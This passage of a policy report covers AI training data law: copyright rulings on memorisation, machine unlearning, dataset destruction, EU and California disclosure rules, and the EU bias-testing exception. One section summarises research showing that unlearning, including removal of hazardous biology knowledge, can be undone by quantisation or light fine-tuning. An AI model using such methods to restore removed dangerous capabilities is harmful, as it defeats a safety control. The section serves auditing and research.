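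OpenAI decided to appeal, and MLex expects the appeal to centre on whether memorisation counts as copying (*OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*). *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a copyright blog, suggests another argument, that EU law might permit rare and unintended memorisation because it allows the incidental inclusion of a work in other material.

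The Munich court went further at the end of July 2026, when it held the AI music company Suno liable to GEMA for damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still contains the picture or song, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

The Freelance describes the GEMA ruling as directly contradicting the Getty ruling. The two courts reasoned differently, but they also had different evidence. GEMA showed that simple prompts produced recognisable lyrics, while Getty did not show that Stable Diffusion's weights stored its photographs. A model can contain nine famous songs without containing most of the other works it learned from. That fits the EDPB's case-by-case approach better than a general rule either way.

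GEMA's victory has limited implications for privacy because models memorise text more readily when it appears many times in the training data. Popular lyrics are all over the web, while a private person's phone number may appear only once. Personal information is most likely to be recoverable from a model when it concerns people with many near-identical pages about them, including some who became known only through a scandal.

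The EU's top court may settle part of the copyright question in a case that a Hungarian court referred to it. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has suggested Google could be liable when its chatbot, Gemini, reproduces news articles. The adviser's opinion does not bind the judges.

### How machine unlearning works

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, give the formal standard. Training involves chance, so retraining on the remaining data could produce many slightly different models. Unlearning succeeds if the models it produces have nearly the same distribution as the retrained ones. For every possible outcome *B*:

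P(unlearned model in *B*) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in *B*) + δ

The same inequality must hold with the two models swapped. The numbers ε and δ set how much difference is tolerable. Suppose 2% of retrained models would, by chance, complete a sentence with a certain phone number. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the share of unlearned models that do so must be between about 1.8% and 2.2%. The unlearning is exact if both numbers are zero and approximate otherwise.

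The obvious way to completely remove data's influence from a model is to delete the data and retrain from scratch. Doing this for every request would be far too expensive for a leading model, so a company would have to collect requests and apply them when it trains its next one. OpenAI's filtering of future training runs works roughly like this, but the data still influences the old model until the company retires it.

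Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed an exact method called SISA that needs less computation than full retraining. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a small model on each, and combines the models' answers by a vote. If someone's data is in only one shard, the developer retrains only that shard's model and can start from a saved checkpoint. In tests, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers.

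This method saves less retraining as deletion requests accumulate. With ten shards, one request means retraining a tenth of the system, but ten requests spread at random will affect six or seven shards on average. Small models trained on separate shards also tend to learn less than one large model trained on everything, so the method is poorly suited to today's chatbots. It also works only if the developer keeps the remaining data and knows which shard holds each piece of it.

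Approximate methods change the weights of the finished model. A common one reverses the usual training step, so that the model gets worse at predicting the text it should forget. Ordinary training on other text protects its general ability. Too few reversed steps leave the information in place, and too many damage the model. If the model forgets so much that it is unusually bad at one person's biography, that is a clue that the biography was in the training data, as Marino and colleagues point out.

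They do not count output suppression as unlearning, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI's blocklist is output suppression. It may be enough to protect someone from curious strangers using ChatGPT, but anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without the blocklist.

### Whether forgotten material can be recovered

Researchers have repeatedly recovered information that unlearning was supposed to remove from models. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this simply by storing the model's weights with fewer digits, as people routinely do to run models on cheaper hardware. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's usefulness, an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge remained after unlearning, and 83% after the weights were compressed to four bits each. Unlearning had changed the weights so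 slightly that rounding undid much of the change.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then tested them on others. The tested facts could not be inferred from the retrained ones, so a model that had lost them should have failed. The retraining recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. Łucki and colleagues (2024) trained a model on only ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the dangerous knowledge that one well-known unlearning method was supposed to have removed.

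Leaving data out from the start works better than trying to remove its effects later. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data. The resulting models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. This supports OpenAI's decision to filter data for future training runs instead of repairing old models. The result is less encouraging for individuals, because text about virology is easier to recognise than every sentence about a particular David Mayer.

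Most of these attacks require control over the weights, which ordinary ChatGPT users don't have. They matter more for models that anyone can download, and for auditors with deep access, who can use the attacks to check a company's claims.

An auditor can show that unlearning failed by recovering the data with an attack, but a failed attack doesn't prove that unlearning worked, because another attack might recover the data. Comparing the model with others retrained without the data would be more conclusive, but this is too expensive at the scale of a leading model, so researchers rely on substitutes such as the attacks described above. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi et al., 2022) shows that training with a record and training without it can produce the same weights, so the weights alone cannot prove that a company removed the record. The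 auditor has to examine the training code, logs and data instead, which means that a company may have to keep a good deal of evidence about a record to prove that it deleted it.

### Destroying datasets under copyright law

Copyright law can require destruction more directly than privacy law. American courts may order infringing copies destroyed at the end of a case, and a settlement can require the same.

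In *Bartz v Anthropic*, authors sued over more than seven million pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books could be fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for roughly 480,000 works. It also agreed that after the final judgment it would destroy the files it had downloaded from the pirate libraries LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, and the copies it had made from them.

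The settlement makes an exception for files that Anthropic has a legal duty to preserve. Without it, Anthropic could have been required to both delete and preserve the same files, because other copyright owners are suing it and may need them as evidence. The settlement has no similar exception for safety research or audits. It also doesn't require Anthropic to destroy or retrain any model, so Anthropic can keep its models after deleting files that would help explain them.

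A record of at least some of the books Anthropic had will survive the destruction, because the parties had to list the eligible books to pay the authors. The list can't show which books were used to train which model or how many times each was used.

In 2022, before anyone had sued it, OpenAI deleted two datasets of books, *Books1* and *Books2*, which had made up about 16% of the training mix for GPT-3. Authors say the books came from LibGen. OpenAI had stopped using the datasets in late 2021, and at first it told the court that this was why it deleted them. When the authors asked for more information, it claimed that its reasons were confidential legal advice. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the deletion, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

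OpenAI's reasons for the deletion matter because an American court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful copyright infringement, and a deletion meant to hide piracy would help prove wilfulness. OpenAI's first explanation is also plausible. Under the storage limitation principle, a company should delete personal data it no longer uses, and keeping unused pirated books is even worse. Whatever the motive, an auditor who wanted to repeat the 2020 check for leaked test questions would now be missing about a sixth of what GPT-3 was trained on.

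If a company discovers pirated books in its archive, keeping them may be a continuing infringement and provides evidence for a lawsuit, but deleting them can look like a cover-up. The safest course for the company is probably to keep them under a lawyer's control until the limitation period has passed and then destroy them, though this does not help AI safety.

### Sealed archives, fingerprints and statistics

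The Canadian compromise is a sealed archive, and a few changes could make it more useful to auditors. An independent custodian could hold one of the keys. The rules could name safety investigations as a permitted purpose, and auditors could run searches inside the archive and leave with only the results. These changes would also make the archive easier to justify under data minimisation, because it would have a defined use and few readers. However, the archive could still leak, and a court could still order the company to produce its contents.

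EU copyright law already lets research organisations that copy works for text and data mining store the copies securely for scientific research, "including for the verification of research results". The exception that commercial AI companies use lets them keep copies only for as long as text and data mining requires. Extending the research exception to independent audits of commercial models would take only a small change to the law's wording, but publishers would reasonably ask who decides what counts as an audit.

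A company can also keep a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of its training data. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. The company can hash every document, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until one hash represents the whole dataset, and deposit that hash with a regulator before training. It can later prove that a particular document was in a dataset of a billion by producing the document and about 30 hashes, which together take up less than a kilobyte.

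With this structure, the company can delete one person's page and keep its hash, so an auditor can still verify the fingerprint of the whole dataset and see that exactly one document is missing. A plain hash of something short, such as a phone number, is unsafe because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. The company can prevent this by adding a secret random value to each document before hashing it, and can delete that value along with the document.

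But a fingerprint can't be searched for unknown problems. Thiel could not have found abuse images in LAION-5B from a fingerprint alone. A fingerprint also proves only that the company had a dataset, not that it trained a particular model on it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes ways to check which data a model was trained on, such as committing in advance to the random choices made during training and testing whether saved versions of the model fit recently seen data unusually well. These checks require the data itself, so an auditor would have to run them before the company deletes any of it.

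The least burdensome option is to keep statistics about the data. A company could record how much text came from each website, how much each filter removed, and which known tests overlapped with the data. It could also keep a compact index of hashed 13-word passages. An auditor could use the index to check whether new test questions appeared in a deleted dataset, almost as well as with the original text. Access to the index would need limits too, because someone could use it to test whether a sentence about a named person had been in the data. The auditor would still need the text itself to trace a harmful behaviour that nobody anticipated.

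## Publishing what a model was trained on: the EU summary and California's law

Records of a dataset help outside researchers only if the company shares them. Since August 2025, the EU has required companies to publish a summary of the data used to train each new general-purpose model, and a similar California law took effect in January 2026. Copyright owners are among the strongest supporters of such rules, but their lawsuits are also one of the main reasons companies publish so little.

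### How a list of sources becomes evidence

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, publishes the full training text of its OLMo models. Its OLMoTrace tool searches trillions of words of training text for word-for-word matches with a model's answer, usually within seconds. A researcher who gets dangerous advice from OLMo can check whether the model copied it from that text. Nobody outside OpenAI can check ChatGPT's answers this way. Even a partial list of training datasets is useful, because researchers can download the public ones and look for abuse images or leaked test questions.

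Copyright owners can run the same searches. In February 2023 Meta published a paper on its first Llama model that listed the sources of its training data and their shares. Books made up 4.5%, and some came from Books3, a collection of pirated copies. That July several authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta and cited the paper. Less than two weeks later Meta released Llama 2 and described its data only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". Meta had probably chosen that wording before the lawsuit, but leading companies have rarely published a list like the first paper's since. The disclosure led to two years of litigation, but Meta owed no damages for the training itself because a judge ruled in its favor on that claim in June 2025.

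The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that legal uncertainty about data collection discourages companies from sharing what they trained on, which makes outside safety research harder. This uncertainty does not legally prevent them from sharing it. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, also blames copyright suits for secrecy about training data. Companies have other reasons for secrecy too. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it refused to describe GPT-4's training data in March 2023.

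Copyright owners want the list, and companies fear it, because it could help show whether a model was trained on a particular work. In the Hungarian case about Google's chatbot Gemini, Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's top court, regards the questions about training as hypothetical because he finds nothing to support the assumption that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). A publisher that cannot find out what a model was trained on may never get a ruling on whether the training was lawful.

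### What the EU template requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, even a free and open-source one, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain for every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning.

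| Part of the template | What the company must publish | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Model name, release date, languages, date of the newest data, and size of each type of data in one of three ranges | Exact sizes and the share of each source |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset, meaning one with over 3% of the public data of its type; a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
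| Licensed data | Whether the company has licences, and for text, images, audio or video | Who granted the licences and for which works |
| Other private datasets | Names of datasets that are publicly known; a general description of the rest | Names of datasets that are not publicly known |
| Web crawling | Names and behaviour of crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | Other domains, individual pages and works |
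| User data | Whether the company used chats or data from its other products, and which products | Amounts |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market; some information about other models | Amounts |
| Other sources | A description in words | Individual works |
| Processing | Steps taken to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Details of filters, and how the company selected data to improve the model |

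Trade secrecy explains most of the right-hand column. The Commission required less detail about licensed data because the copyright owners already know about the deal. That makes sense for copyright, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether a model learned from licensed virology journals, because the researcher is not a party to the deal. The size ranges are also too broad to reveal much, since the top range for text starts at 10 trillion tokens and leading models are likely to fall in it.

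The list of domain names is the most useful part for outsiders. If a company crawled ten million domains, it would have to name a million of them. Those would probably hold most of the text, but most personal blogs and photographers' portfolios would be missing. The Commission recommends that companies voluntarily answer questions from the owners of unlisted sites. Small and medium-sized companies have to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

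*EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) points out that the template doesn't make clear whether to rank domains separately for each type of content or all together. Video files are much bigger than text files, so a combined ranking by file size would be full of video sites and might omit newspapers and medical forums.

For safety research, the worst gap in the EU summary is in the field on illegal content, which covers only material that is illegal under EU law and excludes choices about which data to select. A published paper on how to make a virus more transmissible is usually legal, so a company doesn't have to reveal whether it filtered such papers out, even though filtering can make a model much harder to use for developing biological weapons.

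The EU duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. The Commission could enforce the duty only from 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, but it does not check whether the company used a particular book.

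### What three published summaries reveal

Large companies were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

All six companies have since published some. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the model's release in the EU. Two of its details are useful for safety research. Some of the data dates from as late as 6 August 2026, so the training set could include test questions that were online before then. OpenAI also used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate training data, so a researcher who finds a strange bias in one of those models has a reason to look for it in Astra.

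Much of the rest is vague. The only public dataset that OpenAI names is Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. Common Crawl publishes new versions regularly, and a researcher can't tell which pages were in the training data without knowing which versions OpenAI used. Where the template requires domain names, OpenAI gives categories such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". OpenAI answered the yes-or-no question of whether it has licensing agreements with copyright owners by adding a box labelled "Other" and ticking only that.

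Two of OpenAI's answers are puzzling. It reports that it began collecting its crawled data in about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. It also answers "no" when asked whether it trained Astra on users' interactions with the model, but "yes" for its other products, which include ChatGPT. Perhaps OpenAI means that those users were talking to earlier models. Someone who read only the "no" would still be misled about whether OpenAI trained Astra on user interactions.

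Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has similar gaps. Anthropic mentions Common Crawl and unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and data. It describes the crawled domains by mentioning maths sites and endings such as ".com" and ".org". It gives the kinds of model it used for synthetic data but doesn't name the models. The summary does reveal that some of the text came from physical texts Anthropic had acquired, and that Anthropic may train on its employees' use of unreleased models.

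Anthropic lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" as its measures against illegal content, but doesn't say what it removed or how much. In 2025 the company published experiments on filtering weapons-related text out of training data. A safety researcher would want to know whether Opus 5's training data was filtered this way, but can't find out from the summary.

The Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project, was much more open about its Apertus models. It completed every field and has released the code for rebuilding the training set, so researchers can search the text. Blankvoort and colleagues scored the summaries on 242 criteria, and Apertus came first, with 93% for transparency (clear and complete information) and 97% for usefulness (how easily people can find, understand and act on it).

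*GPAI Training Transparency*, an online tracker from the same Dublin group, the AI Accountability Lab, shows how large the difference is. It gives Apertus an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. These grades measure how well a company filled in the form, not whether its data was safe or lawful. A company that uses only licensed images can easily score well, because the template requires little information about them.

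### The first months of enforcement

The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that no company had named the websites it crawled. The lab's researchers had trouble finding some of the summaries. xAI's summary for Grok mentioned no measures to remove child sexual abuse material. The lab's tracker has since grown to 80 summaries, and the lab believes another 46 models should have one.

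The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Commission had contacted developers that had published no summary or had ignored its informal questions. That puts more pressure on companies that publish nothing than on those that publish something vague. A company with a vague summary may still reasonably think that publishing a full list of domains is riskier, because thousands of website owners could use the list against it.

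### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) applies to generative AI systems that are available to Californians. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers twelve categories of information. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, how the developer cleaned them, when it collected them and whether they include synthetic data. Unlike the EU template, the law also requires developers to disclose whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information. But it doesn't provide a standard form or require a list of websites.

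Disclosures under California's law have been even less informative than those in Europe. Orr describes OpenAI's, which lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, human-labelled data and user data. Copyright owners can't tell from it whether their works are included, and a safety researcher would learn less from it than from the Astra summary.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law in December 2025. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A trade secret loses its legal protection once it is public, so xAI argues that the state is taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It also argues that the law is too vague and that it compels the company to speak, in violation of the First Amendment.

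Earlier rulings give xAI's trade-secret claim some support. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, because publication would have taken the tobacco companies' trade secrets. The state's most obvious answer is that AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary, which a developer can write without giving the proportions of its sources or the settings of its filters.

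The speech claim depends on what kind of statement the law requires. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote for the state's governor, notes that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the rule is not unduly burdensome. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, sided with X, another Musk company, against a law that made social networks report how they define terms like hate speech. Whether a dataset contains personal information is closer to a plain fact than those definitions, which are opinions on disputed questions.

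On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). However, a court must find that a win is likely before it can suspend a law. The ruling therefore does not establish that AB 2013 is constitutional.

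California's justice department called the ruling a "key win" and promised to keep defending the law, CGTN (2026) reported. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported California in a brief filed in July, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). It argued that AI companies control what the public can learn about their systems, and that transparency laws help people make informed choices.

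xAI has meanwhile published an EU summary for its model Grok 4.5, as Maynard found in a comparison of the summaries. This makes it harder to believe that any summary at all would destroy its secrets. xAI could reply that the EU template has built-in protection for trade secrets and that AB 2013 does not. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), from a European think tank, argues that even full EU summaries would expose no real secrets because the leading companies train on much the same data. That is plausible for the names of sources. The proportions and filters are more valuable to a competitor, and neither law requires companies to publish them in detail.

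### Who needs which details

Copyright owners consider the European rules too weak. In March, Fortune (2025) reported their complaint that a draft of the EU's code of practice offered "no meaningful assistance" in enforcing their rights against AI companies' crawlers. Authors need to know whether a company copied a particular book, and they can't learn that from a template that requires nothing more specific than domain names.

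Safety researchers mostly need other things, such as the proportions of the data, what the filters removed and the ability to search the text. Orr argues that they also need to know why a company made its choices, because a list of contents doesn't show the judgements behind it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by researchers at Stanford, describes a gap between the goals of transparency laws and the information those laws require. The EU summary has this problem because the Commission hopes it will serve copyright owners, privacy regulators, scientists and competitors all at once.

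Because these groups need different details, a law could give them different levels of access. The AI Act already lets a regulator, the AI Office, request confidential documentation on where a company's training data came from and how the company selected and cleaned it, but outside researchers have no such right. The Digital Services Act could be a model, because it lets vetted researchers obtain data from the largest online platforms to study risks to society. Vetted AI researchers could search the training text under the same limits as auditors of a sealed archive. This would do little for copyright owners, and companies would worry that a court might order the researchers to hand over what they found.

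A legislature could also limit how courts use disclosures. American courts don't allow evidence that somebody repaired a staircase after an accident to be used to prove negligence, because people might otherwise avoid making repairs. A similar rule could stop copyright owners from using a published summary to prove infringement. But the EU created its summary partly to help copyright owners enforce their rights, and the rule would defeat that purpose.

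In the United States, such a rule would also protect companies less than it seems to, because plaintiffs in a lawsuit can get access to the training data itself through discovery. In 2024, The New York Times's lawyers searched OpenAI's datasets on machines the company had set up for them. Secrecy is therefore a bigger obstacle for people who have no grounds to sue, including most safety researchers.

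Axel Voss, the German politician who drafted the European Parliament's position on AI and copyright, took the opposite approach in 2025 by proposing that the law presume a company used the work in dispute if it fails to meet its transparency duties. This would make saying nothing riskier than publishing a list. In March 2026, the Parliament called for new copyright rules on AI training (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for 'permanent' fix for AI copyright*, 2026). The Commission's consultation on the subject closed on 3 November.

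Licensing removes the legal risk for the works it covers and pays their owners. It can also leave the public knowing less about what a model was trained on, because the contracts are often confidential and the EU template requires almost no detail about licensed data. Companies that license more of their data could therefore publish even shorter summaries.

### How well models trained on open data perform

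A company could avoid most of this conflict by training only on text that is in the public domain or licensed for anyone to use. It could then publish the entire dataset. Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues tested this in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025). They collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, old books and government documents, and trained two models with seven billion parameters each.

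The smaller training run used one trillion tokens, about as much text as Meta used to train its first Llama model of the same size. The open model scored about 42% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 35% for Llama. It was also better at writing code. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations, it scored only 63% against Llama's 76%. One likely reason is that openly licensed collections contain few of the blogs and personal stories in which people describe ordinary life.

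So at this size, open text worked about as well as unlicensed web text. But the first Llama dates from early 2023, and in the same paper a newer model of similar size, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did far better than either. Common Corpus, an open collection from the French company Pleias, has about two trillion tokens, while OpenAI and Anthropic each report using more than ten trillion. Nobody has yet shown that a leading model could be built from open text alone.

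A less drastic option is to train on the ordinary web but leave out sites whose owners object. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan et al., 2025) compared models of 1.5 billion parameters trained with and without those sites. Leaving them out made almost no difference to general knowledge, but performance in biomedicine fell when the major publishers were missing. That is a safety problem if people ask the model about their medicines.

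Open licences don't remove every legal risk either. People sometimes upload other people's work under a licence they had no right to grant, and a developer that collects millions of documents can't check them all. The GDPR still applies to openly licensed text that contains personal data, such as a Wikipedia biography.

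## Using sensitive data to test for bias: the EU's exception

Suppose a lender's AI model approves 6,000 of 10,000 loan applications. It approves 4,950 of the 7,500 applicants from one ethnic group (66%) and 1,050 of the 2,500 from the other (42%). If the lender has not recorded anyone's ethnicity, it can see the overall approval rate of 60% but not the gap of 24 percentage points between the groups.

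Such a gap can appear even when the model is not given ethnicity, because postcodes, names and job histories often differ between ethnic groups. The gap alone does not prove unlawful discrimination, since the groups may also differ in income or debt. But the lender has little reason to look for a cause until it knows about the gap.

### Why Article 9 makes this hard

Ethnicity is special category data, which Article 9 of the GDPR bans companies from using unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special category data, so the lender can compare men with women under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

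One exception is explicit consent, but it has to be freely given, and an applicant who needs a loan may not feel free to refuse. The people who agree may also differ from those who don't, which would distort the measured gap. Another exception, for substantial public interest, needs a basis in EU or national law, and the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 provides one. It lets organisations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equal treatment, as long as they don't use it for decisions about particular people.

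In an EU country without a law like that, Article 9 could be a legal barrier to testing. It could also conflict with Article 10 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems, including credit-scoring systems, to look for biases in their data and correct them. If a lender could do this only by recording ethnicity, the AI Act would require what Article 9 forbade. The AI Act's drafters therefore wrote an exception.

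### The conditions of the exception

Article 10(5) of the 2024 Act let providers of high-risk systems use special category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In July 2026 the EU moved the exception to a new Article 4a and kept its six conditions, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* reproduces.

| Condition | What the lender would have to do |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively | Consider made-up applications first |
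| Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | Store ethnicity under a code instead of a name, where the marketing department cannot use it |
| Strict and documented control of access | Name the few people who may open the file, bind them to confidentiality and log each access |
| No transfer to other parties, and no access for them | Run the test itself |
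| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set an end date before starting |
| Written reasons in the company's GDPR records | Explain why the test needed ethnicity and why other data would not do |

Strict necessity also limits how many people's ethnicity the lender may record. A random sample of 400 applicants would include about 100 from the smaller group and would measure the gap to within about 11 points, which is enough to detect a gap of 24 points. With all 10,000 applicants, the margin falls to about 2 points. The lender would struggle to justify recording everyone's ethnicity for a first check, but it might need to record that much data to check whether a correction had reduced the gap to 3 points.

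The deletion rule is awkward because bias can return when the lender updates the model or a different mix of people applies, and the lender would then have to collect the data again. It can still keep the number of approvals in each group, since totals for groups this large don't identify anyone.

### Whether the exception is a legal ground

Lawyers disagreed about whether Article 10(5) itself gave permission to use sensitive data. Some read it as the EU law that Article 9's public-interest exception calls for. A recital to the 2024 Act supported this reading by describing bias correction as a matter of substantial public interest. Others thought a company first needed another basis for an Article 9 exception, because the conditions in Article 10(5) applied "in addition to" the GDPR. Article 10(5) would then have been nearly useless to a lender whose country had no suitable law, since it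 would have added conditions without giving permission.

The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), largely settles this. Its recital 9 describes the exception as "a legal basis" and says the safeguards are meant to ensure compliance with Article 9's public-interest exception. Recitals don't bind courts, but courts use them to interpret the articles. The law firm DLA Piper also reads Article 4a as creating a specific legal basis.

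The lender also needs one of the ordinary grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR, as the EU's top court confirmed in December 2023 in a case about health data. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, a provider can cite its legal obligation to look for bias. Until then, and for companies that test voluntarily, the most likely ground is legitimate interests, which gives applicants a right to object.

### What became law in July 2026

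The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025 as two packages, one amending the AI Act and the other amending the GDPR and several other laws. Only the first has passed. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the Parliament voted on 16 June 2026, the Council voted on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July.

| Proposal | Status in December 2026 |
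|---|---|
| Extend the bias-testing exception to more companies and systems | Law |
| Postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties | Law: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data | Council rejected it; Parliament has not adopted a position |
| Name legitimate interests as a ground for developing and running AI | Council supports it; not law |
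| Allow leftover sensitive data in AI training sets | Council supports it with limits; not law |

Article 10(5) covered only providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. A bank that buys a scoring model is a deployer, so the exception did not apply to it, even though it has the applicants' records. The vendor was covered but usually has no such records, and the ban on sharing kept the bank from passing them on. Article 4a now covers deployers too. It also covers AI systems and models that are not high-risk, if the suspected bias is likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The recital's example is software that scores applications for public permits.

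In January 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, accepted a wider exception. But they recommended that the use of sensitive data remain strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, as the National Law Review reported. The Commission's draft had required only that the use be "necessary". The adopted text restores "strictly" for every company that uses the exception.

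The exception's new position in the Act also affects when companies can use it. Article 10(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU deleted it six days before that date, so no company could ever rely on it. Article 4a is in the Act's first chapter, which already applies. A lender can therefore use the exception now, about a year before the AI Act requires it to look for bias.

A lender may prefer to delay testing for bias, because finding a 24-point gap would give rejected applicants evidence. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive, facts that suggest discrimination can shift the burden of proof to the lender. Article 4a does not protect lenders from this, which discourages voluntary testing even though it is lawful. American credit law partly solves this problem by making the results of certain voluntary self-tests privileged if the lender corrects the problems it finds.

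### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The second package concerns the data companies train on. Its most disputed clause would amend the GDPR to state that a company may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI. Companies already do so, and the EDPB accepts in its draft guidelines on web scraping that they can if they meet the usual conditions.

The Council, which represents the member states, rejected the clause in its April draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. It then restored the clause as Article 88bis in the position it announced on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

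Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes the Council's limits on sensitive data. A training set could contain such data only if the company had not set out to collect it. A company that found it would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The lender has to collect data on ethnicity on purpose, so it would still need Article 4a. Companies that removed every mention of ethnicity from their training data would also have less material for checking later whether that data was skewed.

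The privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, called the October position a "digital expropriation of Europeans". Noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that the text would make almost any use of personal data lawful "in the context of AI", and that the safeguards the Council added only repeat existing duties. Cornelißen reads the text more narrowly, because the balancing test is part of legitimate interests and would remain. On that reading, a regulator could still object to a particular training set, but a company would start from a much stronger position if the GDPR itself named AI training as a suitable purpose.

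The Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) records a different objection from Latvia, that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) cites a European Trade Union Institute study predicting that the package will weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers have used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work, and such requests can also help outsiders find bias that an employer has not looked for.

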